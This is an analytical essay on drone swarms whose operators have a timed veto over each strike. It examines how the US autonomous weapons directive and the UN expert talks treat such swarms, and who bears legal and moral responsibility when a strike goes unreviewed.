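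Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how a military chooses to use it. It describes the Altius, a drone that the US company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target. The conclusion seems right, but it makes the category hard to verify from outside, because switching from operator consent to an operator veto might take only a software update.

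### The exemption for defence

Operator supervision alone doesn't exempt a weapon from senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and again before fielding, with a different under secretary taking one of the places. The exemptions for supervised weapons depend on what the weapon defends, and the 2023 version widened them:

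| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except humans | Materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) |
| Bases with people in them | Static defence | Static defence, including by networked weapons based elsewhere |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
| Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Defence of those on operations |

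For bases and crewed platforms, the weapon must also be used for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defenders. Patriot and Phalanx meet this condition, but a swarm that searches a road for trucks to attack does not.

The exemption covers weapons that intercept an attack. Applying it to a strike on a parked rocket launcher would stretch the wording too far, because the launcher isn't yet attacking anyone. A commander might argue that destroying the launcher protects a base from its rockets, but by that reasoning most strikes on enemy weapons would count as defence.

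The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser because it doesn't require local defence or an attack of any particular kind. A commander could argue that a swarm hunting anti-aircraft guns is defending other drones, and the wording doesn't clearly rule this out. Officials would probably hesitate to accept this argument for a swarm that searches a whole district for guns, but it is more plausible for one that strikes a gun already firing at it.

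The length of the veto window could also affect how a swarm is classified. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. If a swarm guarding a base gives its operator two seconds to intervene, it arguably isn't operator-supervised and would lose the exemption. However, the directive doesn't set a minimum time or define unacceptable damage.

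Weapons exempt from senior review must still pass realistic tests and a legal review. The armed forces must also document why the exemption applies.

### What the senior review covers

Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that trained people can understand the controls, that tests have covered likely enemy actions, that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes that could cause failures. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming and decoys, so a test of the veto that includes neither would be hard to justify.

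Under the 2023 directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials don't have to eliminate wrongful strikes. This resembles the earlier calculation that weighed wrongful strikes against lost lawful ones, except that the officials choose the weight.

An approved swarm needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This list doesn't include the number of drones or the length of the veto window. Yet by the earlier estimate, going from 30 to 120 drones cuts the effective veto probability from 0.60 to 0.32, even if the software, the road and the trucks stay the same. Officials could address this by approving the swarm only up to a stated number of drones per operator and with a stated minimum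 veto window.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 version drops that wording but requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph, so they still seem to be required when the senior review is waived.

### Does choosing a group make the swarm semi-autonomous?

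A manufacturer who wants to avoid senior review has a better argument than calling the attack defensive:

1. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.
2. Before launch, the operator selected the enemy vehicles on the road.
3. The swarm attacks only those vehicles.
4. So the swarm is semi-autonomous, and the veto is an extra safeguard.

The argument works if the operator picked a convoy of 12 vehicles that a surveillance drone is still watching, which is similar to the 2023 directive's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The argument fails if the operator only approved "any launcher on this road until noon", because the directive states that a general class or a specific type of target, such as one model of tank, isn't a specific target group. The 2012 version used that phrase without defining it, which left manufacturers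 more room to interpret it.

Just Security describes an in-between case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks, even within a limited area, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

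At 20 kilometres an hour, the tanks could travel nearly seven kilometres in 20 minutes, so they could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. Tanks from other units may be there too, along with wrecks and perhaps tanks whose crews are trying to surrender. Unless the software can recognise the original tanks, it will search for anything that resembles a tank, which is a type of target rather than a specific group.

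A reasonable test is therefore whether a person or sensor has kept track of the group since the operator chose it. The directive's treatment of homing missiles is consistent with this test. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use it so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view when its seeker switches on. Crews can't have the same assurance with a swarm that searches a road for two hours.

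If an operator really selected every vehicle in advance, he needs the veto mainly for changes, such as a bus that has joined the convoy. But if he needs it to catch farm trucks that the software has mistaken for launchers, the software is selecting the targets.

### Lost links, screens and human judgement

Under the 2012 directive, an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost its communications link could not select and engage targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The drone in Florida that continues its attack without contact would have complied, because the operator had clicked on its target. The rule didn't cover supervised autonomous weapons, so it didn't specify what a veto-window swarm should do when jammed.

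The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule, but two of its general requirements bear on the problem. One is its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon fails. Since the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, a swarm that proceeds after losing contact with its operator seems to fall outside the definition. A manufacturer could argue that the design provides a veto and the enemy has merely blocked it, but under that reading the requirement to allow for failure would have little effect.

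The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A commander could make a working radio link one of these constraints, and the swarm would then have to hold whenever the link dropped. Otherwise, the directive doesn't clearly require it to hold.

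The rules on interfaces are also general. An interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. The 2023 version adds that it should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. A countdown labelled "attack starts unless you stop it" would meet that requirement better than one labelled "awaiting review". But the directive doesn't require a picture of the target or a separate stop button for each strike, so a single button that deactivates the whole swarm might satisfy it.

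Finally, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment.

The flexibility has advantages, since a minimum veto window that suits a hunt for trucks could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. But the flexibility also lets officials approve a weak veto if they think the commander exercised enough judgement before launch. The phrase covers commanders as well as operators, so it doesn't require anyone to judge each strike, which makes it looser in this respect than most versions of meaningful human control.

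The directive does require officials to verify, before fielding, that tests or exercises have shown that the controls and training allow such judgement. The planted errors described earlier would be a good way to show this, though the directive doesn't require them.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year after that. News searches on 4 December 2026 found no updated directive, although the Department could have posted one without press coverage.

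The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as letting people monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For a veto, this is weaker than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon. An operator who switches the swarm off after learning of a wrongful strike has taken corrective action, even though it comes too late to protect the people struck.

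On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He was concerned about changes that would shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into a wrongful strike to get an ally to close its bases to US forces. Decoys that kept the operator busy would help an enemy do this.

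Two think-tank and legal commentaries call for clearer definitions, but for different reasons. Just Security argues for keeping the directive's structure and explaining how tightly a specific target group must be bounded. This would settle more cases for a veto-window swarm, since whether the swarm needs senior review depends on that boundary.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, including software that directs weapons. If a central program picks trucks and sends each drone to one of them, a manufacturer might claim that no drone is autonomous because none chooses its own target. The current definition of "semi-autonomous" already makes that claim weak, since an operator must select the targets and the directive defines an operator as a person. CSIS's wording would remove the remaining doubt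 about which part of the swarm officials have to review. CSIS still wants the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and it expects people to move "onto the loop rather than in it".

US targeting doctrine may also be moving in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision that the military approved in April 2026. The revision describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is close to management by exception, though monitoring need not include a veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be true, since the doctrine describes the future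 and the official described current practice.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could eventually put such doctrine into effect. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests, so the organisation under the most pressure to field swarms might also test whether their vetoes work.

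### What the UN experts agreed

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

In 2023, states at the UN talks asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore discuss possible rules without agreeing that the rules would ever be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session.

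The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A veto-window swarm seems to qualify, as under the US directive, because it can do all three while the operator is silent. The operator's ability to intervene doesn't take the swarm out of the category, because the draft describes what the weapon can do without intervention.

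The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final report keeps a characterisation of these weapons, restricts those that can't comply with international law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. This summary includes neither a veto nor a duty to let people deactivate a weapon. The requirement for human control might imply both, but governments that disagree about what control requires can interpret it differently.

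Human Rights Watch also reports several cuts to the text, and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Omitting design and development is serious for a veto window, because designers choose the timeout default and the announcement's contents long before a commander uses the swarm.

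The US directive is stricter on some of these points. It covers design and development and requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. An American manufacturer would therefore still have to meet these requirements at home, at least until the update, while a manufacturer elsewhere might not.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the treaty's Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but they didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

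Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments can be right, because states have agreed to write something down after more than ten years of discussion, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

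The split is mainly between states that want binding rules soon and a few military powers that don't. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement in the September text.

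Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of which belong to the treaty. Those 70 are a majority of the treaty's members, but its rules require consensus. The Red Cross cites a larger figure, the 163 states that supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument.

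A binding treaty might allow some veto-window swarms. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A treaty on those terms would ban a swarm that targets soldiers on foot, even if an operator could veto its attacks. It might allow a swarm that targets military trucks, within limits, unless the swarm's errors made it too unpredictable. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a truck with a driver counts as a human target.

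National guidelines would leave these questions to each government. The US directive's definitions could change more than once before the experts finish their work in 2028, because the president has ordered annual reviews.

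## Responsibility of an operator who does not object

A treaty could limit which swarms commanders may use, but some wrongful strikes would still happen, and investigators would have to ask who was responsible. If the operator had a veto window, they would probably start with him, because he apparently could have stopped the strike and didn't.

Suppose the swarm mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, announces the attack, and kills the two people beside the truck. The operator never objected. This could have happened in at least four ways:

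| Case | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Unopened | His queue was full, and he never opened the announcement |
| Unfinished | He opened it late, and time ran out before he could judge it |
| Missed | He read it, looked at the picture and took the irrigation pipes for rocket tubes |
| Allowed | He saw that it was a farm truck and let the strike go ahead |

A larger swarm kills more people by mistake, but the operator is less often at fault. By the earlier estimates, with 30 drones the veto window closes before the operator reviews about 10 in 100 wrongful engagements, and he misses the error in another 27. With 120 drones, about 52 go unreviewed and he misses the error in 14.

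### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* also lists this duty as customary law, which binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

The operator who recognised the farm truck clearly broke this rule. The other cases are less clear because the treaty doesn't specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. If it means the operator, no mistake became apparent to him when he misread the picture or never opened it. A duty that starts only when someone notices a problem would also give operators a reason not to look.

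Another duty in the same article partly closes this loophole by requiring those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The legal scholar Marta Bo notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that lawyers apply the duty to suspend to people who carry out an attack as well, and she counts the operator among them. She accepts that someone could argue that monitoring an attack isn't the same as carrying it out.

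Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes a more practical test from Sassòli and Quintin, which depends on who has "the practical possibility to take precautions" and knows the risks. By this test, the operator with a full queue had no duty he could carry out, but the commander did, since he could have sent fewer drones or set a longer window.

Breaking these duties isn't automatically a crime. War crimes law doesn't punish a failure to take precautions as such, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

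### When silence is a war crime

Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as launching or directing an attack. An operator who lets a countdown run out has not launched or directed an attack in the ordinary sense.

Under a doctrine called commission by omission, most national legal systems can convict an operator who does not object. The doctrine treats failing to prevent harm as equivalent to causing it. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who watches a person drown when he could easily have saved them. The doctrine applies only to people who already have a legal duty to act, so a lifeguard would be a closer comparison. Bo argues that supervising a dangerous thing, including an autonomous weapon, can create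 such a duty. The person must also have been able to act.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act under a duty. The Rome Statute has no equivalent general rule because its drafters couldn't agree on the requirements, and scholars disagree about whether it covers omissions anyway. Liability for omissions also usually applies to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I requires an attack to cause death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack, whatever the result.

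Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute differ on the required state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, the accused must have acted "wilfully". According to Bo and colleagues, the Red Cross and international tribunals interpret this to include recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not ordinary negligence. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the ICC declined to extend this to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Some lawyers still dispute that reading.

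The operator who allowed the strike therefore has the weakest defence. He was practically certain that it would kill civilians, which satisfies the mental element in both treaties even if he didn't want anyone to die. A national court that accepts commission by omission could probably convict him. The ICC might not, because he only stayed silent. Prosecutors could reply that switching the swarm on was an act, but he knew nothing about the farm truck when he did it.

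The operator who missed the error made an honest mistake, which is not a war crime under either treaty. Some states do punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others use disciplinary measures. US military law defines simple negligence as taking less care than a reasonably careful person would in similar circumstances. If careful operators miss 30% of errors under the same conditions, one miss is weak evidence of negligence. A log showing that he looked at each picture for only two seconds would be stronger evidence. But Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias and opaque interfaces can keep users from noticing a risk, which makes negligence harder to prove.

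If time ran out before the operator finished his review, his responsibility depends largely on what he had noticed. With three seconds left, he might have thought there was a one in four chance that the truck was civilian and done nothing, even though he could have vetoed the strike without finishing the review. A court could call this reckless, which may be enough for liability under Additional Protocol I but probably not under the Rome Statute as the ICC has interpreted it. If he had noticed nothing odd, he is in much the same position as an operator who never opened the announcement, because neither knew that the strike was wrongful or had time to find out.

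The cases without intent face a further obstacle. When a swarm hits civilians because it can't tell them apart from soldiers, the attack seems more likely to be indiscriminate than deliberately aimed at civilians. According to Bo, neither treaty defines a separate war crime for indiscriminate attacks that break the rule of distinction, the duty to tell civilian from military targets. The Yugoslav tribunal and the ICC have dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians, which fits awkwardly when nobody aimed at civilians.

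No international court appears to have ruled on whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon can be a war crime. These conclusions are therefore predictions about how judges might apply rules written for other situations.

### Commander, designer and state

The commander can't rely on the argument about omissions, because launching the swarm is an act. His responsibility depends on what he knew. With 120 drones and a 30-second window, about 373 strikes an hour go ahead without review. If one in 50 of these is wrongful, there will be about seven wrongful strikes an hour, so he can be practically certain that some will happen, though he can't know which strikes they will be.

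A court would probably hesitate to count that as knowing that his attack will kill civilians, because any large air campaign is practically certain to hit some civilians by mistake, and the law doesn't treat every such campaign as a crime. But the same arithmetic could help show that he was reckless, especially if he could have added operators or used fewer drones.

Prosecutors might also rely on command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and article 28 of the Rome Statute require commanders to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known about the crimes, which is much easier to prove than intent.

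However, Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that this doctrine requires a human subordinate who has committed a complete crime. A drone isn't a subordinate, since nobody can discipline it or put it on trial. The operator is a subordinate, but a crime also requires a guilty mind, so the doctrine clearly applies in only one of the four cases, when the operator knowingly allowed the strike. Oddly, if a commander gives the operator so much work that the operator never learns of any mistake, the operator commits no crime for which the commander might have to answer.

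Spadaro discusses an opposing view from Buchan and Tsagourias, who think a commander can be held responsible if the weapon carried out a prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, even if nobody below the commander had a guilty mind. They compare this with cases in which a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but his superior is still responsible. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never have a guilty mind. Her reading fits the existing doctrine better, though theirs would leave fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

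Designers are even harder to convict. To convict a designer of assisting a war crime, the ICC would have to find that he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A designer who makes attack the default may know that some strikes will go ahead unreviewed, but few designers want their software to kill civilians. He may also have finished his work years before the war began, as one member of a large team. Bo and colleagues think a closer link between developers and the crime is conceivable if they update the software during a conflict.

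A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty of a crime. The rules cover any violation of the laws of war, by act or omission, including a failure to take precautions. If the army never properly reviewed whether the swarm was lawful, that failure is itself a breach. The state could therefore be responsible in all four cases, though it might argue that the farm truck strike was an accident that broke no rule. Bo and colleagues say the line between an accident and a breach is unclear for autonomous weapons.

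### The same operator under consent

Suppose the same operator sees the same picture, but the swarm attacks only if he approves:

| Case | Veto window | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened | The strike goes ahead, probably without any crime by the operator | No strike |
| Unfinished | The strike goes ahead, and he may be reckless if he ignored a doubt | No strike, unless he approves without finishing |
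| Missed | The strike goes ahead, and he is careless at most | He approves the strike, and is careless at most |
| Allowed | A possible war crime by omission | A war crime by a positive act |

Requiring the operator's consent before a strike prevents the deaths for which he is least to blame. It also removes the legal difficulty about omissions when he knows the strike is wrongful, because approving it is an act. But it changes little when he misses the error, because he would approve the strike by mistake instead of failing to veto it.

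Morally, some people would see a larger difference in that case. Their argument might go like this:

1. Killing is worse than letting someone die, other things being equal.
2. An operator who approves a strike kills, but one who doesn't veto it only lets people die.
3. So the operator who misses the farm truck does something less bad with a veto window.

The philosopher James Rachels attacked the first premise in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought both men equally bad. Defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die reply that it matters in other cases. Most people think a surgeon may let five patients die for lack of organs, but may not kill a healthy person to save them.

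The second premise is more doubtful here. If the operator switched the swarm on, his silence is like a driver's failing to brake for a pedestrian, and we would say that the driver ran the pedestrian over. If the commander launched it, the operator is more like a railway signalman who fails to stop a train. The signalman didn't start the train, but his job exists because trains kill people. Even if the operator only let the deaths happen, he has less of an excuse than a passer-by would.

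It also seems strange for the operator's guilt to depend on a default that someone else chose. If he does not object before time runs out, the people beside the truck die only if the system is set to proceed rather than hold, yet he may have been equally careless under either setting. The proceed setting arguably gives him more reason to be careful, since he knows the system will attack if he does nothing.

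The default does matter for the responsibility of the person who chose it. An army's own drone killed the two people by the truck, so it makes little sense to say that everyone in that army merely let them die. If the operator only allowed the strike, the person who launched the swarm with that default looks more like someone who killed them.

### What an overloaded operator could have done

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. When the convoy produces 12 announcements at once, we can't blame the operator for not objecting to the nine he has no time to review. Criminal law follows a similar principle. Spadaro notes that blame requires that a person could have avoided the wrongful act, and considers it unfair to convict an operator who had no way to intervene.

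An operator who was unable to review the announcements is not excused if that was his own fault, for example because he was watching football while his queue filled up. It's harder to judge someone who accepted the post knowing the work was impossible. A civilian could have turned the job down, but a soldier may face punishment for refusing.

Even if the operator couldn't review those nine strikes in time, he may still have been able to see that they were about to go ahead unreviewed and stop the whole swarm. That would also stop lawful strikes, so whether it is worth doing depends, as with a default of holding fire, on how heavily a wrongful strike counts.

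It seems unfair to expect the operator to decide during a countdown whether to pause the swarm. The commander can settle this in advance, for example by ordering him to pause it whenever more than three announcements are waiting. If he ignored such an order, his workload would no longer excuse his failure to object. The excuse is much stronger if his orders told him to keep the swarm attacking, or if he had no control that could stop it.

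### Blame without control

People may blame the operator anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a complex system's failure often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

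A veto window could easily shift blame onto the operator in this way. The log would show that the system announced the strike and that the operator didn't object, but perhaps not that 11 other announcements were waiting. Elish's cases don't show that this always happens, and US Central Command ultimately saw no grounds to discipline anyone for the Patriot shoot-downs. Even an operator who isn't punished can lose his career or blame himself for the deaths.

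Other writers worry that nobody will be responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and so can't fairly answer for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
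2. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon causes such a death, neither the programmer nor the commander controlled its choice.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

A veto window answers Sparrow's objection only if the operator had a real chance to stop the swarm's choice. If the operator never had time to open the announcement, the responsibility gap remains. Elish's concern then applies as well, because people can now blame an operator who doesn't deserve it.

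The best objection to Sparrow is that the swarm's errors may be predictable as a group. Nobody knows which farm truck it will mistake for a launcher, but if realistic tests show that one announcement in 50 is wrongful, the commander knows roughly what he is risking. Artillery shells also sometimes land in the wrong place, and we don't conclude that nobody is responsible for firing them. Spadaro cites the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who considers the accountability gap overstated. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a swarm enters a place unlike its test sites, because the swarm's error rate there may be unknown.

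### The commander who followed approved settings

A natural reply to both worries is that responsibility moves to the people who set the veto window and the swarm size. They had weeks to think, could estimate how many strikes would go unreviewed, and could have chosen differently. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) similarly proposes that "advance control directives" could make people morally and legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does later.

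But suppose officials tested the swarm with 30 drones, found an effective veto probability of 0.60, and then approved it for up to 120 drones per operator. A commander launches 120 with the approved 30-second window. By the earlier estimate, the veto now stops only about a third of wrongful strikes, and one that it doesn't stop kills the two people beside the farm truck.

The commander has a good defence, at least for the first launch. Bo and colleagues say that users may assume good faith on the part of people involved earlier, including those who tested the weapon and wrote its manual. They add that using a weapon outside its approved conditions can help to prove intent or knowledge, and this commander stayed within them. The officials who approved 120 drones based on a test with 30 therefore seem to bear more of the responsibility.

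Those officials may say they relied on the manufacturer's figures, and the manufacturer may say the army decided how many drones to fly. Each could be partly at fault without having done anything a court would call a crime. In that case, the state may be the only party the law can hold responsible.

After an hour, though, the commander's position changes. If his records show that 373 strikes went ahead unreviewed, he knows something the officials may not have known. Their approval set a maximum, so he could send 30 drones next time. If he sends 120 again, he has made that choice himself. Buchan and Tsagourias argue similarly that a commander could be negligent if he knows of an available software update that would make the weapon more accurate and doesn't install it.

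Responsibility can therefore move up the chain of command, as in the reply, but it can also move back down as people learn more. There is also no fixed amount of it to share out, so an operator who recognises a farm truck and lets the strike go ahead is fully responsible for that choice, even if the commander was reckless to send so many drones.

Bo proposes a treaty duty to ensure meaningful human control, which states would turn into specific duties for identified people. They would be criminally responsible for failing to stop an unlawful attack only if they had a clear duty and were able to carry it out. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) favours a relatively strict version of human control, with supervision throughout the operation and the ability to intervene. Under Bo's test, an operator who supervised throughout but had no time to open the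 announcement would not be criminally responsible.
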